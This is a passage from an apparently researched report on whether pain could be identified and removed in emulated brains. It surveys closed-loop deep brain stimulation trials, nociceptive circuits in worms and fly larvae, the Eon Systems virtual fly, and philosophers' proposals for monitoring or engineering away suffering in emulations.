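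Pain that persists after a lesion is therefore weak evidence of degeneracy by itself. The lesion may have missed its target, as in many failed cordotomies, or the region may never have contributed to the pain. The evidence is much stronger when removing two parts together has an effect that removing either one alone does not, as in the mice with two parallel routes.

Distributed pain processing need not involve the whole brain. Predicting pain from scans required only about 30% of the brain, and pain could depend on far fewer regions than that. If any one of three regions could sustain pain on its own, removing all three would abolish it and leave the other 483 intact. Researchers would still have to find those three among 19 million possible triples and learn what else the emulation would lose without them.

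## Brain stimulation guided by recorded pain signals

Removing pain permanently would require finding every route that can sustain it. An alternative is to leave the brain intact, detect when a patient is in pain, and stimulate the brain until the pain eases. This requires only a signal that accompanies the pain and a site where electrical current reduces it, even if the pain originates elsewhere. In a small trial, this approach cut pain by half or more in five people whom other treatments had not helped, but the researchers had to search for the signal and the stimulation site separately in each person.

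### Fixed targets and fading relief

Doctors have used deep brain stimulation (DBS), which delivers current through implanted electrodes, to treat chronic pain since the early 1970s. Shirvalkar, Sellers and colleagues review the usual targets in *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain* (2020). Stimulating the sensory thalamus replaces pain with tingling, and in an early study it relieved facial pain in four of five patients. Stimulating the periaqueductal grey or the tissue next to it produces warmth in the painful area. The pain relief from this stimulation seemed to come from the body's own opioids, since the opioid blocker naloxone abolished it. But in another study, morphine still worked for the 12 of 45 patients who became tolerant to the stimulation, so opioids may not fully explain the relief.

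The manufacturer Medtronic ran two large trials, with 196 and 50 patients, aiming for at least 50% pain relief in half the patients after a year. Neither trial reached that goal, according to Dipietro, Ramos-Estebanez and colleagues (2026) in *Electromagnetic neuromodulation for chronic pain*. The trials are poor evidence for or against stimulation because, as Shirvalkar and colleagues point out, they had no placebo group, used the same two targets for very different kinds of pain and lost track of many patients.

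Relief also tends to fade, at least at some targets. *Efficacy of intracranial surgical treatments for chronic pain* includes two series of patients, one of 11 and one of 5, who had ACC stimulation. Within six months, their pain had fallen by an average of 54% and 55%, respectively. After more than a year, it was only 6% and 14% below its original level. But the same review lists 16 patients with electrodes in the sensory thalamus whose pain was still 78% lower after more than a year.

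A trial plan from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) suggests two reasons why stimulation loses its effect. The nervous system may adapt to constant stimulation, or a fixed programme may not match pain that changes from hour to hour. If either is right, stimulating only when the patient is in pain should help.

### How a closed loop works

Conventional DBS runs continuously or on a schedule, while closed-loop DBS uses brain activity to determine when to deliver current. In *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory Chronic Pain*, Shirvalkar, Veuthey and colleagues (2018) argued for using it to treat pain.

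The implanted electrodes first record local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of the many neurons around each contact. Several times a day, the patient rates the pain and makes a short recording. A computer measures the strength of the rhythms at different frequencies in each recording. Researchers then train a machine learning model on many pairs of recordings and ratings to find which rhythms go with more pain. The trained model resembles the scan-based pain signatures, but it applies to one person.

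Once trained, the model can estimate a person's pain from a new recording without the person having to report it. If the estimate passes a threshold, the device delivers current. It then measures again, and stops the current when the estimate has fallen far enough.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the severe pain. Suppose a patient is in severe pain 30% of the time, and the model detects 80% of that time but also raises a false alarm during 20% of the rest. The current would be on for 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of the time, and more than a third of that would be unnecessary. With a higher threshold, the model might detect only 60% of the severe pain and raise false alarms 5% of the time. The current would then be on for about 22% of the time, but the patient would get no help during 40% of the severe pain. A false alarm is less serious here than in surgery, because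 it only delivers some unneeded current, while a cut based on a misread signal can't be undone.

A loop can also fail without its own measurements showing it. If the current weakened the recorded rhythm without relieving the pain, the device would switch off as if the stimulation had worked, and only the patient's ratings could reveal the mistake.

### Four people recorded at home

Before building such a loop, Prasad Shirvalkar's team at UCSF had to find out whether any signal tracked chronic pain in everyday life. In a study published in 2023, they implanted electrodes in the ACC and the orbitofrontal cortex of four people, three with pain after a stroke and one with phantom pain after losing a leg. UCSF (2023) reports that the participants rated their pain about three times a day and then used a remote control to record 30 seconds of brain activity. *First Long-Term Brain Recordings in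 Chronic Pain Patients Yields “Biomarker”* (Schwaller, 2023) reports that they did this for 78 to 184 days.

In all four people, the models could distinguish high from low chronic pain using activity in the orbitofrontal cortex alone, and the relationship between this activity and pain held for months. The pattern of activity within the region was largely different in each person. The recordings also showed rhythms in the pain. Science News' *Brain implants have revealed a signature for chronic pain* mentions two participants whose pain rose and fell over roughly three days.

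The researchers also applied painful heat in the laboratory. In two participants, the activity that went with this pain came mainly from the ACC and was briefer than the activity that went with chronic pain. A model trained on one kind of pain didn't work for the other. Most of the scanning studies used pain caused by pinching or burning volunteers, so they may not help find the signal for chronic pain.

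The orbitofrontal signal may track pain without helping to cause it. Paul Geha, a pain researcher who wasn't involved, told Schwaller that the electrodes were probably picking up a later stage, in which the brain evaluates the pain. Poor sleep or low mood could also affect both the signal and the pain rating. Because the team recorded from only two regions and deliberately avoided the thalamus and somatosensory cortex, the study can't show that the orbitofrontal cortex tracks chronic pain better than the rest of the brain. Shirvalkar expects other regions to carry such signals too.

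A recorded pain signal can still be used to guide stimulation in a closed loop, even if the signal doesn't cause the pain. It only has to indicate when pain is present, provided that the stimulation relieves the pain.

### Ten days of searching in each brain

In August 2025, the team posted *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, which reports a trial of the loop in six people with nerve pain that no available treatment had relieved. Three had pain after a stroke, one had a spinal cord injury, one had nerve damage from chemotherapy, and one had complex regional pain syndrome, which can cause severe pain in a limb.

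Each participant spent ten days in hospital with temporary electrodes in many parts of the brain. The researchers stimulated one place after another, mixing in sham stimulation so that neither they nor the participant knew which was real. Stimulating several of these places relieved pain quickly. Most were along the pathways that link the cortex with the thalamus and the striatum, a group of deep structures involved in movement and motivation. Near the end of the ten days, one participant, Ed Mowery, said his pain had stopped.

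Five of the six patients had enough pain relief to receive permanent electrodes. The sixth, who had a rare syndrome after a stroke, had little relief and left the trial. The researchers then recorded the five patients' brain activity at home, trained a model for each patient and built the loops, which also adjusted to sleep. In Mowery's case, it took about a year before the signal reliably triggered the stimulation.

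In the final test, participants received real and sham stimulation at different times, again without anyone knowing which was which. Oman Observer's *Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that real stimulation reduced average daily pain by about 60%, while the sham gave almost no benefit. Lindell's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* reports that pain intensity fell by 50% with real stimulation and rose with the sham. The two figures may refer to different measures of pain. Participants also took 18% more steps with real stimulation and 1% more with the sham.

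The current was on 7% to 55% of the time. Some participants benefited for up to three and a half years, much longer than relief lasted in the two ACC series. Two stopped taking painkillers, and two others took far fewer. But one participant had an infection that required removing the device on one side, another had trouble speaking for several months, and Mowery had a brief seizure during the mapping.

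### Whether a signal survives the second operation

The mapping is useful only if the permanent electrodes pick up much the same activity as the temporary ones. Surgeons remove the temporary electrodes and implant the permanent ones weeks later, but can't place them in exactly the same spots. *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* (Leriche, Wozny and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the activity matched at 17 sites in five people from the same trial.

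The new contacts were on average 2.1 millimetres from the old ones. At every site, the strongest rhythm in the first recording had a counterpart within 1 Hz (one cycle a second) in the second. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly lenient because the researchers compared the strongest early rhythm with whichever later rhythm was closest in frequency, even if a different one had become the strongest.

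At sites used only for recording, the signals differed more when the new contact was further from the old one. At sites that had also been stimulated, the difference was not clearly related to distance, possibly because months of stimulation had changed the tissue's activity. If so, treatment might gradually make a model trained beforehand less accurate.

Leriche and colleagues compared recordings made when the pain was equally strong, so that a change in pain couldn't explain a change in the signal. This tested whether the brain's background rhythms are stable, but not whether a pain signal found in hospital still predicts pain at home.

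### What the trial leaves open

The reported benefit comes from people chosen because stimulation had already helped them. Counting the sixth participant as having no relief would lower an average of 50% to about 42%, which would still be a large effect in people with no other options. The selection may also have excluded some people who could have benefited. Relief from stimulating the ACC can take up to three days to appear, so a short test could miss a good site.

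It's also unclear whether the loop mattered, because the trial didn't compare it with continuous, regular or randomly timed stimulation in the same places. The participants may have done better than earlier patients only because someone had spent ten days finding the right spot. Shirvalkar accepts this, saying of the personalised approach that "it's not proof that it's necessary". Sanders (2026), in *Personalized brain stimulation can ease chronic pain*, reports lasting relief in a series of three patients after a week of mapping. This supports the value of the search, but it can't separate the effect of the search from that of the timing either.

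The team used the participants' ratings both to train the models and to judge the result. The sham periods make it unlikely that the participants were merely saying what the researchers hoped to hear, and the step counts and reduced use of painkillers support this. However, people may walk more because they mind their pain less, and one of the team's aims was to reduce suffering even where some pain remained. An average fall of 50 or 60% still leaves a good deal of pain, and Mowery has about one bad day a week.

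Some pain may be unavoidable with this design, because the loop must detect a pain state before it can respond. Mowery describes feeling the pain start in his foot and then go away. A device that predicted pain might act sooner, but the models in this trial were trained to recognise pain that was already present.

### Different places, perhaps the same circuit

The trial might seem to show that each person's pain depends on different parts of the brain. The sites that Leriche and colleagues analysed suggest a more complicated picture:

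| Participant | Sites with permanent electrodes | Strongest rhythm in the right thalamus during mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right thalamus, left caudate, ACC on both sides | 13.4 Hz |
| 2 | Right thalamus, right ACC | 21.3 Hz |
| 3 | Right thalamus, left globus pallidus, subgenual cingulate on both sides | 6.7 Hz |
| 4 | Right thalamus, left caudate, left ACC | 6.2 Hz |
| 5 | Right thalamus, left caudate, left ACC, right superior frontal gyrus | 9.2 Hz |

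The caudate is part of the striatum, the globus pallidus is a deep structure that receives signals from the striatum, and the subgenual cingulate lies just below the front of the ACC. No two people had the same set of sites, but all five had an electrode in the right thalamus and at least one in the cingulate cortex. The team used some sites for stimulation and others only for recording, so the overlap doesn't mean that stimulating the thalamus relieved everyone's pain. The overlap may partly reflect the team's choice of candidate regions, which they selected for their suspected links with pain.

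Most of these places belong to the same loops between the cortex, the striatum and the thalamus. Current spreads along nerve fibres, so electrodes in different places could be disturbing the same circuit at different points. The trial is therefore better evidence that stimulating several places can control pain than that pain arises in several places.

Pain signals are harder to generalize from one person to another than stimulation sites are. The strongest rhythm in the right thalamus ranged from about 6 to 21 Hz across people, although the electrodes may have been in different parts of the thalamus, and this rhythm may not be the one that changes with pain. A stimulation system that responds to one person's frequencies could well fail to detect pain in someone else.

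A Chinese team has tried using the same brain signal for every patient. *闭环脑机接口体系为神经痛诊疗提供全新方案* (江 and 徐, 2026) reports that people with nerve pain had unusually strong theta rhythms (roughly 4 to 8 Hz) over the front of the brain, and that these correlated closely with their pain ratings. The team built a closed-loop system that stimulates the cortex whenever theta activity passes a threshold. Such a system needs to track one patient's pain through the day, and a signal that separates patients from healthy people on average may do that poorly.

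Doctors can currently reduce some people's chronic pain without knowing where it comes from, as long as each patient can spend months rating their pain to train the device to recognize it. A similar feedback loop could run in software, but an emulation that had never been able to report its pain would have no ratings to train it with.

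## Injury-sensing circuits in worms and flies

Worms and flies have the first nervous systems that researchers are trying to emulate. Researchers have mapped these systems neuron by neuron, so they can kill a known cell and see what the animal stops doing. Killing one pair of cells can stop a worm from escaping some harmful substances, a clearer effect than surgeons have achieved on human pain. But this result only concerns escape behavior. Worms and flies can't report pain, and whether they feel it is unsettled.

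### How a worm backs away

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. When its nose meets something harmful, it backs up and usually turns away. This response relies mainly on the two ASH neurons, one on each side of the head. *Evolution of a polymodal sensory response network* (Srinivasan, Durak and Sternberg, 2008) reports that these neurons respond to acid, heavy metals, bitter chemicals, certain odours, a touch on the nose and solutions concentrated enough to draw water out of the body.

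The ASH neurons connect to command neurons, which control the direction of crawling. Two pairs of these, AVA and AVE, make the worm reverse. *A C. elegans neuron both promotes and suppresses motor behavior* reports that switching on AVA with light immediately triggers a reversal. AVA acts on the motor neurons that drive backward movement, so the shortest route from nose to muscle has only three kinds of neuron.

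Srinivasan and colleagues killed the ASH neurons with a laser in young larvae. A normal worm backs away from octanol, a strong-smelling alcohol, within two or three seconds. Worms without ASH neurons didn't avoid octanol, and they backed away from concentrated glycerol in only about 15% of trials. Killing one of the two ASH neurons made no difference.

In *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis*, Chung, Clark and colleagues (2006) cut only the fibres that connect the ASH neurons to the nose. They put each worm inside a ring of glycerol. None of the worms that had a sham operation crossed the ring, while 77% of those with cut fibres crossed it a day after surgery.

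Four days after surgery, 73% of the worms with cut fibres still crossed the glycerol, about the same as the 77% that crossed a ring without glycerol. If other neurons could take over the cut fibres' function, they would need more than four days, a substantial part of a worm's two- to three-week life.

### Harms that several neurons detect

Responses to some other kinds of harm are harder to block because more than one kind of neuron detects them. Worms without ASH neurons still back away from a touch on the nose in 20 to 30% of trials, because a pair of neurons called FLP also detects it. In *Temperature- and Touch-Sensitive Neurons Couple CNG and TRPV Channel Activities*, killing the AFD neurons reduced withdrawal from heat at the head from 88.5% to 40.2%, and FLP accounted for at least part of the remaining response. Even the response to octanol depends on ASH alone only when the worm has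 food, since two other pairs of neurons help detect octanol when it has none.

Killing one kind of neuron at a time can give misleading results, even in an animal as simple as a worm. In *Lateral Facilitation between Primary Mechanosensory Neurons Controls Nose Touch Perception*, Chatzigeorgiou and Schafer (2011) measured calcium in the FLP neurons, which rises when they are active. They found that FLP responds to a gentle nose touch only with help from two groups of touch neurons, OLQ and CEP. Earlier experiments had suggested that these groups hardly mattered for escape from nose touch, because worms missing just one of them escaped almost normally.

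The help comes through RIH, a neuron with electrical connections to all three groups. When Chatzigeorgiou and Schafer killed RIH, FLP responded much less to a gentle touch on the nose and the worms escaped less often. FLP still responded normally to a harsh touch on the head.

Control of movement is also spread across the command neurons. *NPR-9, a Galanin-Like G-Protein Coupled Receptor, and GLR-1 Regulate Interneuronal Circuitry* reports that killing either AVA or another pair, AIB, roughly halves how often a feeding worm reverses, while killing both reduces reversals by about 80%. According to *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator*, removing any one command neuron does not completely stop movement in either direction.

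These were ordinary reversals, which a worm makes about twice a minute even when nothing harmful is present. Killing the command neurons would therefore impair its steering as well as its escape, while the ASH neurons would still respond to octanol as before. If a worm can feel anything, a lesion at this stage might remove only the visible reaction.

### How a fly larva rolls away

Some wasps lay their eggs inside fruit fly larvae. Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama (2023), in *Nociception in fruit fly larvae*, cite an estimate that wasps parasitise over 60% of larvae. A larva under attack rolls sideways like a corkscrew, which is its fastest form of escape. In the laboratory, a probe at 42 to 52 °C makes it roll at once.

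The larva has roughly 15,000 neurons. Ohyama, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2015), in *A multilevel multimodal circuit enhances action selection in Drosophila*, traced the rolling circuit with electron microscopy and tested parts of it by switching neurons on and off. They found that larvae were more likely to roll when their injury-sensing and vibration-sensing neurons were active together. A wasp attack may well produce both signals.

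*Neural circuits driving larval locomotion in Drosophila* describes the route. Class IV neurons, whose branches cover the skin, send injury signals to the Basin neurons in the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. The signals then reach a pair of command neurons called Goro in two ways. One path stays within the nerve cord, and the other goes up to the brain and back down. These are the main results of silencing or activating each stage:

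| Stage | Neurons | Effect on the larva |
|---|---|---|
| Injury sensing | Class IV | Silencing them impairs responses to harmful heat, pressure, chemicals and light |
| Vibration sensing | Chordotonal neurons | Activating them along with class IV makes rolling more likely |
| First relay | Basin-4 | Silencing it significantly reduces rolling; activating it triggers rolling |
| Command | Goro | Activating it makes rolling more likely |

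*Anatomy and Neural Pathways Modulating Distinct Locomotor Behaviors in Drosophila Larva* reports the results for Basin-4 and Goro. The Goro result shows that these neurons can promote rolling, but not that they are necessary for it. Because Goro gets signals both directly and through the brain, cutting only one path might have little effect.

The class IV neurons are the best target for stopping the larva's defensive withdrawal. *Nociceptive interneurons control modular motor pathways to promote escape behavior in Drosophila* describes their activity as necessary and sufficient for it. But they aren't the main sensors for every kind of harm. Below 10 °C, larvae contract from head to tail or raise their rear end. *Neural substrates of cold nociception in Drosophila larva* concludes that these reactions depend mainly on class III neurons and a different relay, Basin-2.

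Larvae can also escape without rolling. A harmful touch near the head usually makes a larva freeze and then crawl backwards, while a touch near the tail makes it crawl forwards. A larva that can't roll may still respond in these ways, so a researcher who watched only for rolling could overestimate a lesion's effect.

### Flies that stay sensitive after an injury

An injury can change these circuits for a long time. In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization in Drosophila* (2019), Khuong and colleagues removed a leg from adult flies. After the wound healed, the flies tried to escape from temperatures that uninjured flies tolerated.

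The injury had killed neurons in the nerve cord that release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other neurons. When the researchers prevented these neurons from dying, the flies did not become hypersensitive. Disrupting GABA signalling made even uninjured flies hypersensitive.

This resembles one explanation for pain after cordotomy, in which damage removes inhibition from neurons higher up. It also means a map of an uninjured fly wouldn't contain the circuit that produces the hypersensitivity. An emulation would have to reproduce how the injury kills the inhibitory neurons, which the map alone doesn't show.

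### A fly brain model in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, said, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

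Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives a figure of about 140,000 neurons and makes more modest claims, describing the fly as an integration of existing models. The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and colleagues. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total, which decays over time, reaches a threshold. The connectome determines which neurons connect, and predictions about their chemical signals determine whether each one excites or inhibits others.

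According to the original announcement, part of which Human Progress reposted, Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure applies to the brain model before Eon gave it a body, so it doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

Eon connected the brain model to a separate model of the fly's visual system and to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals to the brain model and commands back to the body.

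Eon had to build much of the link between brain and body by hand. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon used only a few of them, including two for steering and one for forward speed, and decided how strongly each should affect the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then produced the leg movements. Eon acknowledges that the visual system activity shown prominently in the video is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

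Critics objected mostly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into movement, and Eon simulated none of them. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, called for careful definitions and agreed tests of success.

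The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thinks even a random network might make the simulated body walk if Eon's method connected the two. Shiu partly agreed, acknowledging that the model was not a full copy of a fly, and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The objections to the video are strong, because the body could already walk and groom, but the objections to the brain model are weaker. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* itself accepts that Shiu's model can predict which neurons respond to a stimulus and identify pathways for feeding and grooming. A model could be useful for studying a lesion in those pathways even if it isn't a copy of the animal.

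### Whether the models can register an injury

None of Eon's inputs corresponds to a burn or a wound. The virtual fly can receive signals for taste, smell, vision and touch on the antennae. Bitter taste is probably the closest to a harmful stimulus. In the brain model, the sight of an approaching object activates neurons that trigger escape, but Eon hadn't connected those neurons to an escape movement in the body. The model also largely lacks learning and other lasting changes, so it couldn't develop the hypersensitivity that real flies show after losing a leg.

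The fly body with a worm's connectome has no injury signals either. In *The digital sphinx*, published in eLife in August 2026, Brunton, Abe and colleagues randomly distributed readings from 148 sensors of the fly's leg and body position among the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The ASH neurons, which detect harmful stimuli in a real worm, therefore received an arbitrary mixture of signals about the fly's posture, so silencing them in this model would reveal nothing about nociception.

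Eon's brain model also lacks the nerve cord, where injury signals from a fly's legs arrive. Two connectomes published in 2026 include it. One is the male fly connectome, which Januszewski and Jain say is useful for studying how the brain controls the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes findings from the other, which comes from a female fly.

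In the female fly, most neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in that same part. Central brain regions connect only weakly to these local loops. One cluster of neurons probably responds to threats and strongly influences the cluster for walking. If escape from injury works the same way, the nerve cord could start it with little input from the brain, and silencing the brain might not stop it.

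These conclusions come from simulating how signals would spread through the map, and researchers still need to test them in living flies. Earlier work in flies and worms has found mismatches between the wiring and the way signals travel through it.

The laser experiments would be good tests for a future worm emulation. Removing its ASH neurons should abolish its avoidance of octanol when food is present but leave some of its response to nose touch. Removing RIH should weaken its escape from a gentle nose touch without changing how FLP responds to a harsh touch on the head. A model trained only to crawl like a worm would be unlikely to pass all of these tests.

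### Whether the animals feel pain

Abolishing an animal's response to injury with a lesion doesn't show that the animal was in pain before. Boivin and colleagues write that pain will remain difficult to separate from nociception in animals until someone develops a way to assess what the animals feel. Most of the experiments on worms and larvae measured immediate escape, which could occur without any feeling.

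The best evidence for pain in insects is behaviour that is harder to explain as a reflex. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons and colleagues let bees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when both kinds offered equally sweet food, but used them more when the unheated ones offered less sweet food. They relied on colours they had learned to associate with the feeders, so their brains must have weighed remembered heat against remembered sweetness.

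Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) reviewed this and other evidence in *Can insects feel pain?* and found that adult flies and cockroaches met six of their eight criteria for pain. Flies that have lost a leg also show lasting vigilance, which fits the idea that an injury matters to them beyond the first moment.

Some observations count against insect pain. *Do insects feel pain?* (Eisemann et al., 1984) describes insects that kept putting their full weight on a crushed foot, and a locust that kept eating while a mantis ate it. An animal in severe pain would be expected to protect the injury or stop feeding. The biologist Shelley Adamo has also argued that engineers could build robots that trade off damage against reward, and few people would conclude that the robots were in pain.

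Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Insects that ignore a crushed foot may still feel other injuries, and a robot that behaves like a bee may do so by very different means. But the evidence from bees and adult flies is strong enough to take insect pain seriously. It is much weaker for fly larvae and worms, where most research concerns simple withdrawal. A worm without food uses extra neurons to detect octanol, but adjusting behaviour to circumstances doesn't by itself require feeling.

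### Why a mammal may be harder

Killing a worm's ASH neurons is more like numbing a person's nerve than removing a pain circuit from the brain. Numbing a nerve can stop a person from feeling a burn, but some human pain continues without signals from the body. If killing the ASH neurons caused a worm something like phantom pain, a test of whether the worm crosses a ring of glycerol wouldn't detect that pain.

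Mammals also have many more neurons for each job and probably more alternative routes. Researchers can silence all neurons of one type at once in mice, and could do the same in software, but they would still have to find every type that can sustain pain.

The right target can differ even between worm species. In *Pristionchus pacificus*, another species that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, worms without ASH neurons still avoided concentrated glycerol in 36% of trials. Also killing another pair, ADL, reduced this to 17%. In *C. elegans*, killing ADL made no difference. In a third species, killing ASH alone abolished the response to nose touch, and FLP did not contribute. These differences appear among worms with similar nervous systems, so a target found in one of them is a poor guide to which neurons matter in a mouse or a person.

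Some of the molecules are more widely shared. Boivin and colleagues note that channels of the TRPA family help fly larvae detect harm, and that a mutation in the human TRPA1 gene causes a rare syndrome of painful episodes. But related molecules can have different functions. Larvae need the Piezo channel to respond to harmful pressure. Mice and people need its relative Piezo2 for gentle touch and for the pain that touch can cause after an injury, but not for detecting harmful pressure in healthy skin.

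## Where an intervention in an emulated brain could act

Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain, and according to Mineault, today's virtual fly brains aren't conscious. But several writers have proposed ways to spare a future emulation from pain. Researchers could block injury signals from the simulated body, change the brain model itself, or watch the running model and step in when it seems to be in pain. None of these would stop every kind of pain, and it would be hard to tell which kinds had stopped.

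### Virtual painkillers

The best-known proposal comes from Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and former computational neuroscientist, whose *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) suggests judging how we treat virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The news site BioEdge reports that this means assuming an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one.

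Evidence could overturn this assumption. In *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg told Ars Technica that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest that the model isn't a close copy. He said activity equivalent to an epileptic seizure would suggest that the model probably isn't conscious.

Sandberg expects virtual painkillers to be "way better than real painkillers", because researchers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. A virtual painkiller could affect only the neurons that researchers chose, unlike a real drug, which spreads through the body and has side effects.

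Sandberg also mentions leaving the pain systems out of the simulation, which is a much bigger change than leaving out injury signals. Researchers know fairly well which nerve fibres carry injury signals, but to leave out the pain systems they would have to know which parts of the brain produce pain and what else those parts do. Removing more of a mouse's brain also weakens the analogy with a real mouse, so there is less reason to assume that the emulation has a mouse's mind, and researchers can learn less about mice from it.

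As noted in Ars Technica, painkillers would be enough only if pain were an animal's only source of suffering. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also wants researchers to give virtual animals a good quality of life.

### Engineering pain away

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes changing the brain's response to injury. In *The Technological Elimination of Pain is Both Feasible and Possible* (2012), he starts from pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't mind it. He divides pain processing into four levels: sensors in the skin, the representation of their signals in the spinal cord and brain, an unconscious sense of damage and danger, and conscious thought about the damage.

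Goertzel suggests that in asymbolia, pain signals don't properly reach the unconscious sense of danger. A brain implant might block that step on command, letting people choose how much a pain hurts. Goertzel thinks it would be even easier to build an artificial intelligence that feels little or no pain, since it could reason about damage from the start.

The 2012 article is about humans and AI systems, not emulations. In *The Logic of Pain and the Poverty of Punishment*, Goertzel later extended the argument to uploaded humans, but accepted that nobody yet understands how asymbolia works. This gap is serious because an implant would need a target, and the few known cases don't identify one.

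Goertzel also warns that inducing asymbolia in young children or animals would probably kill them quickly, because they wouldn't mind injuries and couldn't reason about them. Researchers could repair an emulated mouse's body, so its injuries needn't be fatal, but the mouse still wouldn't behave normally.

### Watching for signs of suffering

Another approach leaves the brain model intact. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of people and trains to work. The company could monitor Emma and prevent her from entering states that correspond to pain or suffering in humans.

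In 2022, the two philosophers had set out a fuller version of this idea, called Access Monitor Prevent (AMP). "Access" means knowing what an emulation feels, and it depends on an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose scientists replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. If the finished copy had very different experiences from the person, then at some point replacing a small part of the brain must have changed them a lot. Switching that part back and forth between neurons and chips could make an apple look red, then green, then red again. The person would notice nothing, because the processes behind their thoughts and words would be working as before. The two philosophers consider this too implausible to accept, and infer that such a copy, if it is conscious, has experiences similar to the person's.

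Researchers would then monitor the emulation for the functional markers of human suffering and keep it out of states with those markers, either by shielding it from harm or by changing how it processes harmful stimuli. But the basic version of AMP forbids removing a "pain centre", even if someone found one. The altered emulation would no longer match a normal human, so researchers couldn't use the argument to infer what it felt.

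AMP's proposers discuss relaxing this rule to allow an artificial form of asymbolia, or a change in how good or bad everything feels. Suppose a burn scores −8, a scratch −2 and a good meal +5. Dividing the negative scores by 10 would turn the burn into −0.8 and the scratch into −0.2. Adding 10 to every score would instead give 2, 8 and 15. Either way, the emulation would still prefer a scratch to a burn, and so have a reason to avoid the worse injury. But both changes assume that researchers could find and rewrite something like a single scale in the brain. Such a scale might be hard to find, because neighbouring neurons in the amygdala can have opposite effects on pain.

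In 2025, Bradley and Saad were more pessimistic. Emma spends much of her training in states outside the normal human range, where a monitor based on human brains might not recognise suffering. The company also has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself. Disabling her pain centre from the outset might make her suffer less, but it would probably impair her in other ways. Unfamiliar states are less of a problem for a close copy of one healthy brain, but the problem would return once researchers had silenced a large part of it.

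### Five places to intervene

For an emulated mammal, the main options compare as follows:

| Intervention | What it would stop | What could remain | What else the emulation would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out injury signals at the nerves | Pain from injuries to the simulated body | Pain that arises without these signals | Withdrawal reflexes; learning from injuries |
| Block the relays below the cortex | Most injury signals on their way to the cortex and amygdala | Pain that starts above the block; possibly pain felt in the brainstem | Sense of temperature and itch; perhaps normal breathing, hunger and wakefulness |
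| Silence the operculo-insular cortex | Probably some of the pain of a burn | Pain that other regions can produce; central pain | Sense of temperature, some touch and some feelings from the internal organs |
| Silence cells tied to unpleasantness | Some distress and attempts to escape | The intensity of pain; unpleasantness that other cells produce | Possibly the dislike of other bad things, and learning from danger |
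| Monitor for pain, then pause or correct the run | Pain that the monitor recognises | Pain before detection; pain that the monitor misses | Running time; thoughts and memories that a correction overwrites |

Leaving out injury signals requires the least knowledge of the brain and changes it the least. Losing input can itself lead to pain, but software could replace the missing input with activity recorded from an uninjured body. Surgeons can't do this, and nobody knows whether it would prevent the pain. Researchers could also keep the simulated body out of danger.

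This wouldn't help an emulation that was in pain from the start. If the person had chronic pain when scanned, the copy might have it too. Sandberg also told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations. A scanning error in the posterior insula could cause lasting pain, as a stroke there can.

A block at the relays could also stop pain that begins in the spinal cord, such as the pain that follows torn nerve roots. But it would have to cover every parallel route, and blocking the whole parabrachial nucleus could disrupt breathing and wakefulness. Researchers could control breathing artificially, but keeping the emulation awake might be harder.

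The operculo-insular cortex looks like a poor target because silencing it might not stop pain and could cause central pain, which a nerve block would not relieve.

The cells tied to unpleasantness are more promising. Silencing them reduced distress in mice with nerve damage, so it might help with pain that doesn't depend on a new injury. But the experiments were short, and researchers would probably have to find the right cells separately in each emulation.

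A monitor could track activity in the nerves as well as the brain, unlike the implanted stimulators that doctors have tested for chronic pain. An injury signal travelling one metre from a hand to the spinal cord would take 33 to 200 milliseconds in fast fibres, which conduct at 5 to 30 metres a second, and about a second in slow fibres. Researchers could program the emulation to pause during that time and delete the signal before it arrived. For pain that starts in the brain, the monitor could act only once there was enough activity to recognise.

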